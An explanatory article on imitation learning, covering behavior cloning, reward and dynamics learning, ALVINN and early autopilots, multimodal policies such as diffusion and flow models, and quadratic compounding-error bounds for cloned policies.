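# Learning from demonstration: imitating an expert's actions, rewards and dynamics, and how each approach fails

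## What does it mean to learn a task from demonstrations?

Learning from demonstration is a family of machine-learning methods in which a program learns a task from recordings of an expert doing it. Researchers also call it imitation learning, programming by demonstration or apprenticeship learning, though they use these names inconsistently. The approach suits tasks that people can do more easily than they can describe. Ravichandar, Polydoros and colleagues (2020), in *Recent Advances in Robot Learning from Demonstration*, find it most compelling when engineers can neither script the ideal behavior nor define it as maximizing a known quantity, but someone can demonstrate it.

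An "expert" here is whoever or whatever produced the recorded behavior. The behavior need not be optimal, and the expert need not be human. *Robot Learning from Human Teachers* (Chernova and Thomaz, 2014) lists several projects in which a hand-written control program took the teacher's place. The expert's quality still matters because, as Ravichandar and colleagues note, a learner that has only demonstrations cannot exceed the teacher's abilities.

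### A car that keeps its lane

Suppose a car has to learn to stay in its lane on a highway. A human drives it for an hour while a computer records the image from a forward-facing camera and the angle of the steering wheel ten times a second. That gives 36,000 pairs of image and angle.

The state, $s$, is the full situation at one time step: the car's distance from the center of the lane, its heading, its speed, the bend of the road and the grip of the tires. The observation, $o$, is the part of the state that the learner sees, here the camera image. Black ice is part of the state but may be missing from the observation. The action, $a$, is the steering angle. A policy, $\pi$, is a rule that gives an action, or a probability for each action, in every state. If the learner has only observations, the policy uses those instead.

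A trajectory is the sequence of states and actions over one run, $s_1, a_1, s_2, a_2, \dots, s_T, a_T$. The horizon is the number of steps, $T$. One minute of driving at ten steps a second has a horizon of 600. A rollout is a run in which the policy chooses the actions and so determines which states it reaches.

The setting also includes a transition function and a reward function. The transition function $P(s' \mid s, a)$ gives the probability of each next state $s'$ after action $a$ in state $s$. In the lane example, it is mostly geometry. A car moving at 20 meters per second covers 2 meters in a tenth of a second, so if it points 0.02 radians (about one degree) to the left of the road's direction, it will be 4 centimeters further left in the next state. The reward function $R(s)$ gives a number for how good a state is. One possible reward is minus the squared distance from the center of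 the lane, which is zero at the center and falls quickly toward the edges. The best policy is the one with the highest expected sum of rewards over the horizon.

The states, actions and transition function make up a Markov decision process. This is a model of how an environment's state changes under an agent's actions and random events (Van Roy, 2025, *Markov Decision Processes Lecture Notes 01*). "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action.

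In this notation the hour of driving is a set of pairs,

$$D = \{(o_1, a_1), (o_2, a_2), \dots, (o_N, a_N)\}, \qquad N = 36{,}000.$$

Theoretical work often assumes that the learner sees everything relevant, and writes $s$ instead of $o$. The demonstrations contain no rewards. Toussaint (2024), in *Imitation Learning*, includes this in the definition of the problem, so the learner has to extract whatever it needs from the trajectories without a stated objective.

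That leaves it somewhat unclear what counts as success. Toussaint distinguishes following a similar trajectory, as when a robot imitates a gesture, from reproducing the effect of the demonstration, such as driving without a collision. For the lane-keeping car, only the effect matters. Playing back the recorded steering angles in order would copy the driver's movements exactly, but the car would leave the road at the first bend it reached half a second early. Some robot methods do choose actions mainly by elapsed time. Ravichandar and colleagues point out that these methods assume the starting conditions and the elapsed time are nearly enough to determine the right action, which may be true for an arm bolted to a bench but is not true in traffic.

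### Actions, rewards or dynamics

The learner can fit three kinds of function to the same recordings. In behavior cloning, it fits the driver's actions with a function from observation to steering angle. It can instead fit a reward, a function from states to numbers under which the driver's conduct scores well, and then search for a policy that also scores well. Or it can fit the dynamics, a function that predicts the next state from the current state and action, and plan with its predictions.

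Cloned actions, a learned reward and a learned dynamics model remain useful under different changes of circumstances. If we replace the car with a van, a reward for staying in the center of the lane still makes sense, but the cloned steering angles and the model of the car's motion are both inaccurate. If we keep the car but want it to park, the model of its motion is still good, but the reward is useless. The dynamics model also contains nothing about where the driver wanted to go, so someone has to supply a goal or a reward before it can produce any behavior.

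| What the learner fits | Input | Output | What else it needs | What it produces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Action | State or observation | Action | Nothing beyond the recordings | A policy, ready to run |
| Reward | State, sometimes with the action | A number | A simulator or dynamics model, and an optimizer | A reward function, then a policy that maximizes it |
| Dynamics | State and action | Next state | A reward or goal, an optimizer, usually further trials | A predictor, then a policy or plan based on it |
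| Symbolic plan (a variant of dynamics) | Descriptions of the world before and after each action | Preconditions and effects of each action | A goal and a planning program | An ordered sequence of actions |

The entries under "what else it needs" can be hard to supply. Lecture slides from Brown University (2024) on a well-known reward-learning method list as its first assumption that the transition function is known well enough to compute the best policy for a given reward. That is a strong assumption for a physical machine. Atkeson and Schaal (1997), in *Robot learning from demonstration*, avoided it by having their robot learn the reward from the demonstration and the model of the task from its own repeated attempts. The dynamics approach can also involve further trials. *Safe Exploration of State and Action Spaces in Reinforcement Learning* (2014) describes one such method, which records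 the teacher, fits a dynamics model to all the trajectories so far, computes a near-optimal policy for that model, and tests the policy on the real system.

A symbolic plan relies on a model that describes each action by its preconditions and effects, rather than by physics. In *A Framework for Robot Programming in Cobotic Environments* (Liang, Pellier and colleagues, 2018), users guided a robot's arm to move a red block from zone D to zone A. Comparing the world before and after gives a precondition (red block on D) and an effect (red block on A), and a planning program can chain such actions toward any goal it can reach with them. A single demonstration doesn't show how general the rule should be. None of the 11 participants noticed at first that the rule should cover blocks of other colors or require zone A to be empty, but they all did after watching the robot fail.

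The table's grouping differs slightly from the usual one, which comes from *A Survey of Robot Learning from Demonstration* (Argall, Chernova and colleagues, 2009). That survey sorts the ways of deriving a policy into mapping functions, which go straight from state to action; dynamics models, also called system models; and plans. It has no separate class for learned rewards. As Liang and colleagues summarize the scheme, a system model combines a transition model with a reward function, which may come from the user or from the demonstrations. The idea of fitting the reward as a separate mapping comes from work on inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward function that would explain the expert's behavior. *A survey of inverse reinforcement learning* describes this inference as a specific form of learning from demonstration and adds that many researchers regard the reward as the most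 succinct description of a task. Later overviews also give the reward its own class. Ravichandar and colleagues divide the field by whether the outcome is a policy, a cost or reward, or a plan.

No single scheme is correct, and real systems mix the categories, but the split between actions and dynamics has held up well. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues, 2026) gives two prominent current examples. Vision-language-action models turn images and instructions into robot actions, while world models learn to predict how a scene will develop, often from internet-scale collections of images and video.

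### Where the recordings come from

The lane-keeping data come from teleoperation, in which a person operates the machine through an interface, here a steering wheel, while the machine's own sensors record what happens. The interface can also be a joystick, a tablet or a virtual-reality headset. The operator does not have to be in the room, so the method scales. Chernova and Thomaz describe a project in which people steered a robot through a maze from a web page. The researchers pooled nearly 80,000 data points to train one policy that could replicate the task almost perfectly. According to EPFL's *Learning From Demonstration* (2022), the quality of the learning depends on how good the interface is and how experienced the teacher is. The interface also limits which robots a person can control. In 2014 Chernova and Thomaz counted humanoid robots, with their many joints, among the machines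 that are hard to teleoperate for detailed movement, but by 2020 Ravichandar and colleagues listed humanoids and robotic hands among the successes.

A more direct way to teach a robot arm is kinesthetic teaching, in which a person holds the arm and moves it through the task. Typically, a controller cancels the effect of gravity so that the arm is easy to move, and records the movement (Calinon, 2019). Because the robot itself moves during the demonstration, it can make every motion in the recording. Chernova and Thomaz describe a team that began with eight such demonstrations to teach a two-armed robot to screw a leg into a small table. The team noted that a first set like this can leave gaps. The recordings are also only as smooth as the person's hand movements, and often need cleaning up. The technique is poorly suited to legged robots and robotic hands.

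The robot can also watch a person do the task with their own body, in front of a camera or wearing motion sensors. The person needs almost no training, but learning is harder because the program has to cope with hidden limbs, fast movement and sensor noise before it can learn anything about the task. Shadowing falls between watching and teleoperation. The robot copies the teacher's movements as they happen and records data with its own sensors. According to EPFL's lecture, these ways of gathering data have not changed very much over the years.

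Watching also raises the correspondence problem, which is how to translate the teacher's states and actions into ones that a learner with a different body can use. In one project that Chernova and Thomaz cite, a sensor suit captured human movement in 35 degrees of freedom (independent directions of joint motion), but the humanoid robot that was to drum and swing a tennis racket had only 30, so the translation had to account for the five missing ones.

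*Experimental and causal view on information integration in autonomous agents* (2016) explains how Argall and colleagues split the problem into two mappings. The record mapping concerns which aspects of the demonstration the recording captures. The embodiment mapping concerns whether the learner can carry out the recorded actions unchanged and get similar results, or must convert them first. Even the lane-keeping car has some trouble with the record mapping, because the driver glances at the mirrors and hears the rumble strip, and the forward camera captures neither. The embodiment mapping is trivial as long as the learner controls the same car. But if the learner controls a van with 4 meters between its axles instead of 2.5, turning the front wheels by one degree traces a circle with a radius of about 229 meters instead of 143, so the van would run wide in every bend if it reproduced the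 recorded angles exactly.

Some recordings contain no actions. A camera on a bridge shows where cars go but not how their drivers turn the wheel. Such data cannot directly train a mapping from states to actions, but they can help to fit a reward. Chernova and Thomaz describe work in which teachers drew paths on a map for an outdoor robot, and ordinary motion-planning software worked out the movements.

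### Supervised learning and the assumption behind it

Supervised learning means fitting a function to examples of inputs paired with the right outputs. Given pairs $(x_i, y_i)$, the algorithm looks for the function $f$, within some family, that makes the average loss

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \ell\big(f(x_i), y_i\big)$$

as small as possible. The loss $\ell$ measures how wrong one prediction is, for example the squared difference between the predicted steering angle and the driver's. Fitting actions is exactly this problem, with observations as inputs and actions as outputs. So is fitting dynamics, with state and action as the input and the next state as the output. Fitting a reward is not, since the recordings hold no reward values to serve as right answers, and this is why it calls for methods of its own.

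The usual guarantees for supervised learning assume that the examples are independent and identically distributed, meaning that each training example and each later input is drawn separately from the same fixed distribution. Under that assumption, the error on examples held back from training is a fair estimate of the error on new ones. Driving data don't fully meet this assumption, because two frames a tenth of a second apart are nearly the same picture, and 36,000 such frames carry far less information than 36,000 unrelated ones. Holding back whole drives instead of random frames deals with most of this problem. The test error is then a reasonable estimate of the on-expert error, which is how badly the learner predicts the expert's actions in states the expert visited.

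When the policy drives the car, each steering angle it chooses helps determine the next camera image, so its inputs depend on its earlier mistakes. This breaks the assumption that training and test inputs come from the same distribution, and no choice of test set can fix it. Once the car has drifted half a meter toward the shoulder, its camera produces images that are rare or absent in the recordings of a driver who stayed in the middle of the lane. This mismatch is called covariate shift. Errors on these unfamiliar images can lead to more errors as the horizon grows.

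## How is a mapping from states to actions trained?

Behavior cloning uses supervised learning to fit a function, usually a neural network, to the recordings. An optimizer changes the network's parameters step by step to lower the average loss.

Training the mapping is a classification problem if the policy chooses from a short list of actions, such as left, right and brake, and a regression problem if the actions are continuous, such as a steering angle. In both cases, the choice of loss determines what the policy does in situations where the expert was inconsistent.

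### What each loss converges to

Suppose a road forks, and in 100 recordings the driver went left 70 times and right 30 times, with nothing in the camera image to distinguish the two groups.

The 0-1 loss is 1 if the predicted action differs from the recorded one and 0 if it matches, so its average is the error rate. The best policy under this loss always takes the most common action, so here it always goes left and is wrong 30% of the time. The 0-1 loss is convenient for theory because it counts mistakes. But most small changes to a network's parameters leave it unchanged, so a gradient-based optimizer can't use it.

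The logarithmic loss is smoother and applies to policies that output probabilities:

$$\ell(\pi, s, a) = -\log \pi(a \mid s).$$

The loss is small if the policy gave the recorded action a high probability, and it grows without limit as that probability approaches zero. The best policy reproduces the expert's frequencies, here 0.7 for left and 0.3 for right. Datres, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Multimodality in Generative Behavioral Cloning*, note that with unlimited data, minimizing this loss is equivalent to minimizing the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the expert's action distribution and the policy's. This divergence measures how much the two distributions differ, and is zero only if they are identical. A policy that samples left and right at the expert's frequencies disagrees with the recorded choice 42% of the time ($2 \times 0.7 \times 0.3$). Always going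 left would disagree only 30% of the time, but it would copy the driver less faithfully.

For continuous actions the usual choice is the squared loss, $(\pi(s) - a)^2$. Its best prediction is the mean of the expert's actions in that state. To see this, write $\bar a$ for the mean. For any prediction $c$,

$$\mathbb{E}\,(c - a)^2 = (c - \bar a)^2 + \mathrm{Var}(a),$$

and only the first term depends on $c$. If we code left as $-1$ and right as $+1$, the answer at the fork is $-0.4$, which doesn't correspond to either road.

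The squared loss is a special case of the logarithmic loss. If the policy outputs a Gaussian (bell curve) of fixed width $\sigma$ centered on $\pi(s)$, its logarithmic loss is $(\pi(s) - a)^2 / 2\sigma^2$ plus a constant. Training with the squared loss therefore amounts to assuming that the expert's actions in each state cluster around one value.

### Two early systems

*ALVINN* (Pomerleau, 1988) described a neural network that steered a converted Chevrolet van at Carnegie Mellon University. The network had 1,217 inputs: 960 for a 30-by-32 video image, 256 for an 8-by-32 laser range finder image, and one for whether the road was lighter or darker than its surroundings in the previous image. These fed 29 hidden units, which fed 46 outputs. A row of 45 outputs represented turns from sharp left to sharp right, and the remaining output passed the road's relative brightness on to the next step.

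The target for this row was a "hill" of activation, with 1.00 at the unit for the correct turn and 0.89, 0.61, 0.32 and 0.10 at successive units on each side. The correct turn would bring the van to the center of the road 7 meters ahead. For a van parallel to a straight road and 1 meter off center, this is an arc with a radius of 25 meters.

Pomerleau trained the 1988 network on 1,200 simulated road images, with the correct turns coming from a program rather than from a human driver. After 40 passes through the images, the network came within two units of the right answer on about 90% of new simulated images. It also drove the van along a 400-meter path through a wooded part of the campus at half a meter per second. Pomerleau hoped to train on real driving next, but warned that the network would need examples of returning to the road center after a mistake, as well as examples of accurate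 driving.

Pomerleau dealt with that problem in a later paper, *Efficient Training of Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation*. The network was now much smaller, with 960 video inputs, 5 hidden units and 30 outputs, and it learned while a person drove. A competent driver stays near the center of the road, so the recordings contain no examples of recovery. Pomerleau's software therefore shifted each camera image sideways by up to seven steps of 0.25 meters in each direction, creating 14 extra views in which the van appeared to be off center. It adjusted the driver's steering direction in each view to compensate for the displacement.

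On long straight stretches, the network could forget how to handle curves after training on thousands of similar images. To prevent this, Pomerleau kept a buffer of 200 images. In each round, 15 new views replaced the 10 images on which the network already did best and 5 random ones. After about 50 rounds, or five minutes of driving at about 4 miles per hour, the network could drive at the van's top speed of 20 miles per hour and handle stretches of road it had never encountered.

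The steering labels for the shifted views came from geometry rather than from the driver. This works because it is easy to calculate how the road would look from 1 meter further left and how the van should steer back to the middle. The same calculations are much harder for a robot hand that has knocked over a cup. Even for the van, the shifts covered only sideways displacements of up to 1.75 meters, not errors in the direction the van was pointing.

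In *Learning to Fly*, Sammut, Hurst and colleagues (1992) cloned pilots in a flight simulator using decision trees (nested if-then rules) instead of a neural network. *A Framework for Behavioural Cloning* (Bain and Sammut, 2001) describes the experiment. Three people each flew the same plan 30 times, from take-off through two turns to a landing, producing about 90,000 recorded events in total. The researchers split the flight into seven stages. For each stage, the program C4.5 built four trees to control the elevator, the rollers that bank the aircraft, the thrust and the flaps. One pilot's take-off rule was to pull back hard on the stick once the plane was moving, until the nose was more than 4 degrees up.

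Much of the work was preparing the data. Pilots take at least a second to react, so the researchers paired each action with the state of the aircraft some time before it. C4.5 could predict only discrete categories, so they divided the control settings into ranges. The program did not account for the order of these ranges, so it treated a slightly wrong setting and the opposite extreme as equally bad. ALVINN's hill of activation avoids this problem because neighboring directions have similar targets.

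The finished autopilots flew very smoothly, because simplifying the trees had removed many of the pilots' inconsistent corrections. But according to Bain and Sammut, an autopilot could fail entirely in a situation outside the range of its training data. They attribute this to the rules, which react to the current situation without representing a goal. Training with noise made the autopilots somewhat more robust.

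### When the expert has more than one strategy

Smoothing out inconsistencies helps if the expert's actions scatter around a single intention. It can be disastrous if the expert has two. Suppose a car approaches an obstacle that is 4 meters wide and 10 meters ahead. In half the demonstrations the expert heads 30 degrees to the left of it, and in the other half 30 degrees to the right. The expected squared loss of a heading $c$ is

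$$\tfrac{1}{2}(c + 30)^2 + \tfrac{1}{2}(c - 30)^2 = c^2 + 900.$$

The minimum is at $c = 0$, a heading straight into the obstacle. The loss there is 900, compared with 1,800 for either of the headings the expert used. More data or a larger network won't help, because zero is the correct solution to the problem as posed.

The car can also hit the obstacle when the split is uneven. If 70% of the demonstrations go left, the mean heading is 12 degrees to the left, which takes the car 2.1 meters to the side of the obstacle's center, but a car 2 meters wide needs 3 meters to clear it. Replacing the squared error with the absolute error gives the median heading, so with a 70-30 split the car would safely go left. But with an even split, every heading between the two demonstrated ones has the same absolute error, including zero, which points straight at the obstacle.

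Making the policy random is not enough either. A Gaussian fitted to the even split has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 30 degrees. About 42% of its samples are within 16.7 degrees of the center, where the heading leads into the obstacle. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) makes the same point about a drone that can pass an obstacle on either side.

Robot arms have a similar problem, because an arm can often reach the same point with its elbow bent either way. Averaging the two sets of joint angles gives a straight arm, which overshoots the point. Datres and colleagues attribute such ambiguity to differences in style between experts, equally good options, and factors missing from the observation. Sammut's team had already encountered differences in style. One pilot might hold altitude with the throttle and another with the elevator, so the team built a separate autopilot for each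 pilot, though this doesn't help when a single pilot has two habits.

ALVINN's row of outputs could represent two steering directions at once. Pomerleau reported in 1988 that at a fork in the road, the network might output two widely different directions, one for each branch, and the steering often swung back and forth between them. A policy therefore has to represent both strategies and also commit to one.

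### Policies that represent a whole distribution

A multimodal distribution has several separate peaks, called modes. The simplest way to represent one is to divide the range of actions into bins and train a classifier with the logarithmic loss. With nine bins of 10 degrees each, the policy in the obstacle example would put half the probability on the bin around $-30$ and half on the bin around $+30$. Coarse bins make actions less precise, and the number of bin combinations grows quickly with the number of action dimensions. A robot arm with seven joints and nine bins per joint has almost 4.8 million possible actions. Predicting each joint separately avoids this growth but doesn't capture which joint angles belong together.

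A mixture policy outputs several Gaussians with a weight for each:

$$\pi(a \mid s) = \sum_{k} w_k(s)\, \mathcal{N}\big(a;\, \mu_k(s), \sigma_k^2(s)\big).$$

Two components centered on $-30$ and $+30$ would solve the obstacle problem, but someone has to choose the number of components in advance.

An energy-based policy assigns each action a number $E(o, a)$, the energy, and gives lower-energy actions a higher probability: $p(a \mid o) = e^{-E(o,a)} / Z(o)$. This can represent almost any distribution. However, $Z(o)$, the sum of $e^{-E}$ over all possible actions, is usually impossible to compute, so training instead compares the recorded action with a sample of other actions. *Diffusion Policy* (Chi, Xu and colleagues, 2023) found this unstable, with success rates that rose and fell throughout training.

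Another option is to give the policy a hidden random code, so that different codes lead to different actions. During training, an encoder produces the code from the recorded action, and a penalty keeps these codes close to the distribution the policy samples from when it runs. Datres and colleagues proved that the code must carry at least $\log K$ units of information about the action to distinguish $K$ equally common modes without error. They also proved that under the usual penalty this information is at most a constant divided by the penalty's strength, so the policy loses the modes if the penalty is too strong.

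Diffusion Policy takes its method from image generators, which start with random noise and remove it in steps. Chi and colleagues replaced the image with a short sequence of robot actions, $A$, and made each step depend on the observation, $O$. Training repeats the following steps:

1. Take a recorded observation $O$ and the expert's actions $A^0$.
2. Pick a noise level $k$ at random and draw noise $\varepsilon^k$ of the corresponding size.
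3. Add the noise to the actions, and have the network $\varepsilon_\theta$ predict that noise from the result.
4. Adjust the network to reduce the squared error between $\varepsilon^k$ and $\varepsilon_\theta(O, A^0 + \varepsilon^k, k)$.

To act, the policy draws $A^K$ from pure noise and repeatedly applies

$$A^{k-1} = \alpha\big(A^k - \gamma\, \varepsilon_\theta(O, A^k, k) + \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2 I)\big)$$

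until it reaches $A^0$, which the robot carries out at least in part before looking again. The numbers $\alpha$, $\gamma$ and $\sigma$ follow a fixed schedule. In the physical experiments, Chi and colleagues trained with 100 noise levels but used only 10 steps to act, which took 0.1 seconds on a consumer graphics card.

The loss is again a squared error, but the policy doesn't output the average heading because the network averages the noise that could have produced a particular noisy action, and that average depends on the action. In the obstacle example, if the noise has standard deviation $\sigma$, the best estimate of the clean heading behind a noisy heading $x$ is $30 \tanh(30x/\sigma^2)$. At $x = 10$, this is only 2.5 degrees when $\sigma = 60$, so the early steps hardly favor either side, but it is 29.9 degrees when $\sigma = 10$, so the late steps take the sample almost all the way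 to the right-hand route. Which route the policy takes depends on the random starting point and the noise added along the way. The predicted noise also gives the direction in which the probability of an action falls fastest. That direction doesn't depend on $Z(o)$, so the method avoids the main difficulty of energy-based training.

Flow models work in a similar way but follow a smooth path. Pan, Anantharaman and colleagues (2025), in *Much Ado About Noising*, describe the version that is common in robotics. Training draws noise $z$ and a time $t$ between 0 and 1, forms the blend $I_t = ta + (1-t)z$, and fits a network $b_t$ to the velocity $a - z$ by minimizing

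$$\mathbb{E}\,\big\| b_t(I_t \mid o) - (a - z) \big\|^2.$$

To act, the policy starts from fresh noise and follows the predicted velocity from $t = 0$ to $t = 1$, taking nine steps in most of the experiments.

Datres and colleagues proved that even these models have trouble with widely separated modes if the function from noise to action is too smooth. In the obstacle example, a continuous function that maps some values of a single noise variable to $-30$ and others to $+30$ must map some value in between to 0. If the heading can change by at most 300 degrees per unit of noise, at least about 4% of the samples will hit the obstacle.

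### Do they succeed because they capture several strategies?

Chi and colleagues tested Diffusion Policy on 15 tasks and reported an average improvement of 46.9% over earlier methods. In one task, Push-T, the robot must push a T-shaped block onto a target, and from some positions it can go around the block on either side. From one such position, Diffusion Policy went left and right about equally often and kept to one side within each run. A mixture policy and an energy-based policy both favored one side, while a policy that first chose among clusters of actions failed to commit to either. On a physical version of the task, Diffusion Policy succeeded 95% of the time, compared with 20% for the best mixture policy and 0% for the best energy-based one. A natural explanation was that diffusion worked better because it could represent several strategies.

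Pan and colleagues dispute this, arguing that earlier comparisons gave diffusion and flow policies better network designs than their rivals. When they trained flow policies and plain regression policies with the same networks on 28 benchmarks, the results were similar on most. Flow had a clear advantage only on a few tasks that required high precision, such as inserting one part into another. They found no substantial gap on Push-T, which is supposed to showcase multimodality.

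They also looked for multiple modes directly by sampling many actions from trained flow policies in ambiguous situations. The actions formed a single cluster each time, and in Push-T all the paths went to the same side. This conflicts with the picture from Chi and colleagues, which shows one position and the best-performing version of the policy. A further test replaced each sampled action with the mean of 64 samples. If the policy had been choosing between left and right, the mean would have gone into the block. Success fell only slightly, from 0.97 to 0.95 on Push-T and from 0.80 to 0.76 on Tool-Hang, a precise assembly task.

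On Tool-Hang, some of flow's advantage over regression may well have come from variation in the human demonstrations. With the original human data, flow scored 0.78 and regression 0.58. Pan and colleagues also collected new data from a deterministic policy, so that no hidden choice between strategies remained, and the gap shrank from 20 percentage points to 8. Flow still won, by 0.72 to 0.64, and they conclude that multimodality can't explain the whole advantage.

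Later work mostly agrees that trained policies have few modes. In *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?*, Lazzati, Stachowicz and colleagues (2026) remark that diffusion policies rarely show much multimodality in practice, and that their own didn't either. Datres and colleagues found little multimodality in standard simulated benchmarks, where regression remained competitive. Driving without a planned route may be different. *Diffusion-2BC* (2026) reports that a basic diffusion policy could express conflicting left and right decisions in a city under this condition, but was inconsistent. It proposes adding a regression loss during training while keeping the policy stochastic when it drives.

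The shortage of modes probably comes more from the data than from the models. Camera images almost never repeat exactly, so each recorded observation comes with only one action, even if the expert could have chosen several. *Explicitly capturing demonstrator multi-modality for distillation into diffusion policies* (Chew Chia, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested this on an artificial task with four valid groups of actions, keeping the dataset at 1,000 pairs while varying the number of actions per observation. With one action per observation, the policy memorized that action and ignored the other three groups. With 100 actions for each of 10 observations, it spread its choices evenly over all four. One action per observation was also enough with 100,000 pairs, because the policy could generalize from neighboring observations.

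One remedy is to return to the same state and ask the expert again, which is practical in a simulator or with a planning program but rarely with a person and a physical robot. In one example from a simulated truck-unloading task, ten samples from the resulting policy reached three of the four possible grasps, while all ten from an ordinary policy went for the same one. This variety is useful if another program will search the policy's suggestions for the best one, or if reinforcement learning will later improve the policy by trial and error, because in both cases an option the policy never proposes is lost.

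Learning a distribution may be unnecessary if a single good action is enough. Pan and colleagues built a policy that guesses an action from the observation, then refines the guess with the same network, which was trained on noisy versions of the expert's action. The policy always gives the same output for the same observation, so it can't represent two strategies, yet it roughly matched flow across their tasks. On the hardest part of LIBERO, a benchmark of simulated manipulation tasks, it succeeded 82.2% of the time, compared with 81.6% for flow and 78.0% for regression with the squared loss. Adding noise without the refinement step did no better than regression, and the refinement step without noise did worse.

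All three kinds of policy had the same error on held-out expert data, so this error did not predict which would succeed. Pan and colleagues also disturbed the expert's trajectories and examined the policies' actions in the resulting unfamiliar states. Flow and the two-step policy stayed closer to the range of actions the expert had used in similar states. Pan and colleagues suggest that this explains the advantage on precise tasks, but they know of no mechanism that would account for it.

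## How fast do errors grow once the learner acts on its own?

A policy can have low error on held-out expert data and still perform badly when it acts on its own, even on a simple task. *An Invitation to Imitation*, a chapter of the draft textbook *Modern Adaptive Control and Reinforcement Learning*, describes a policy that learned to steer in a racing video game from screenshots. Its error on held-out data was close to its training error, but it failed three or four times per lap on average, and more demonstrations never fixed this.

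To describe the gap precisely, let $d_\pi^t$ be the distribution of states at step $t$ when policy $\pi$ has chosen all the earlier actions, and let $d_\pi$ be its average over the $T$ steps. Write $\pi^*$ for the expert. The on-expert error is the probability that the learner disagrees with the expert in a state the expert visits:

$$\varepsilon = \mathbb{E}_{s \sim d_{\pi^*}}\big[\Pr(\pi(s) \neq \pi^*(s))\big].$$

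Covariate shift is the difference between $d_{\pi^*}$ and $d_\pi$. The execution error is $J(\pi) - J(\pi^*)$, where $J$ is the expected total cost of a run and each step costs between 0 and 1. If mistakes had no effect on later states, a learner would make $T\varepsilon$ of them on average. Errors compound if their total number grows faster than $T\varepsilon$.

### The quadratic bound

Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed how bad this can get. For any cost between 0 and 1 per step,

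$$J(\pi) \le J(\pi^*) + T^2\varepsilon.$$

The argument is short if the expert always takes the same action in a given state:

1. Let $\varepsilon_t$ be the probability that the learner disagrees with the expert at step $t$, in the states the expert reaches at that step. These probabilities average to $\varepsilon$, so they add up to $T\varepsilon$.
2. Until its first mistake, the learner has done exactly what the expert would have done, so it is still in states the expert reaches. The probability that the first mistake comes at step $t$ is therefore at most $\varepsilon_t$.
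3. A mistake at step $t$ can spoil that step and all the steps left, which costs at most $T - t + 1$.
4. The expected extra cost is therefore at most $\sum_t \varepsilon_t (T - t + 1)$. Since $T - t + 1$ is never more than $T$, this is at most $T \sum_t \varepsilon_t = T^2\varepsilon$.

One factor of $T$ comes from the number of chances to make a mistake, and the other from the number of steps each mistake can spoil. If mistakes are equally likely at every step, the sum in step 4 is $\varepsilon T(T+1)/2$, about half the bound.

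A run can't have more than $T$ bad steps, so the bound is informative only if $\varepsilon$ is below $1/T$. Over a minute of lane-keeping (600 steps), an error rate of 1 in 6,000 on the states the expert visits would allow up to 60 bad steps, compared with 0.1 if errors were independent. *An Invitation to Imitation* recommends thinking of $T$ as how long one mistake can matter, rather than the number of decisions in the task. If the car always returns to its usual path within three seconds, the relevant horizon is closer to 30 steps than to 600.

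### Two examples of quadratic growth

Some problems reach this upper bound. Sokolov (2018), in *Behavioral Cloning*, works through an example from Ross and Bagnell with three states, which we can picture as a junction, the right road and the wrong road. The expert takes action $a_1$ at the junction and $a_2$ on the right road. The expert would take $a_1$ on the wrong road but never goes there.

Suppose the learner takes the wrong action at the junction with probability $\varepsilon T$, and takes $a_2$ on either road. The expert spends one of its $T$ steps at the junction, so the on-expert error is $\varepsilon T \times 1/T = \varepsilon$. But after a wrong turn, the learner makes a mistake at every step until the end of the run. The expected number of mistakes is therefore $\varepsilon T \times T = T^2\varepsilon$, which equals the bound. With 100 steps and an on-expert error of 0.1%, the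 learner takes the wrong road in 10% of runs and makes 10 mistakes per run on average. If errors were independent, the average would be 0.1.

In an example by Kääriäinen, which needs no special junction, a program labels a sequence by predicting each label from the one before. In Sokolov's version, all the correct labels are the same, and each prediction repeats the previous label with probability $1-\varepsilon$ and flips it with probability $\varepsilon$. During training the previous label is always correct, so the error rate is $\varepsilon$. When the program runs on its own, the previous label is its own prediction, so it usually repeats a wrong label.

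Let $p_t$ be the probability that label $t$ is wrong. A label is wrong if the previous one was wrong and the program repeated it, or if the previous one was right and the program flipped it:

$$p_{t} = (1-\varepsilon)\,p_{t-1} + \varepsilon\,(1 - p_{t-1}).$$

Starting from a correct label, $p_0 = 0$, this gives $p_t = \tfrac12\big(1 - (1-2\varepsilon)^t\big)$. Adding up $T$ steps gives the expected number of mistakes, a formula that also appears in Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2011), *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*:

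$$\frac{T}{2} - \frac{1-(1-2\varepsilon)^{T+1}}{4\varepsilon} + \frac12.$$

With $\varepsilon = 0.01$ and $T = 100$, the program makes about 29 mistakes, compared with 1 if errors were independent. With $T = 10$, it makes about 0.5 instead of 0.1. For small $\varepsilon$, the formula is close to $\varepsilon T(T+1)/2$, so the number of mistakes grows roughly quadratically at first. Growth slows later because a second flip undoes the first, and in a long sequence about half the labels are wrong.

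### Recoverability

The quadratic bound assumes that a mistake can ruin everything after it. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell replaced this assumption with a number, $u$, that measures recoverability. Suppose the learner takes one wrong action in a state it has reached, and the expert controls the rest of the run. The extra cost, compared with letting the expert choose that action too, is at most $u$. If $\varepsilon'$ is the learner's error rate in the states it reaches itself, then

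$$J(\pi) \le J(\pi^*) + uT\varepsilon'.$$

The proof replaces the expert with the learner one step at a time. Suppose the learner chooses the first $t-1$ actions and the expert chooses the rest. Having the learner choose action $t$ as well changes the cost only if the learner disagrees with the expert at step $t$, and then by at most $u$. Replacing the expert for the whole run takes $T$ such changes. The expected number of disagreements is $T\varepsilon'$, so together these changes add at most $uT\varepsilon'$ to the cost.

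For the lane-keeping car, $u$ might be 30 if an expert can always undo a bad steering angle within three seconds. On a mountain road where one bad angle sends the car over the edge, $u$ is as large as $T$ and the bound is quadratic again. If the cost is the number of disagreements with the expert, $u$ is at most 1.

Recoverability doesn't help a learner whose error is small only in the expert's states. In the junction example, if we count disagreements as the cost, $u$ is 1. But the learner makes a mistake at every step in a fraction $\varepsilon T$ of its runs, so its error rate in its own states is $\varepsilon T$ rather than $\varepsilon$, and the bound is again $T^2\varepsilon$. To get linear growth, the learner has to be accurate in the states it reaches itself. Interactive methods such as DAgger try to achieve this by asking the expert for the right action in those states.

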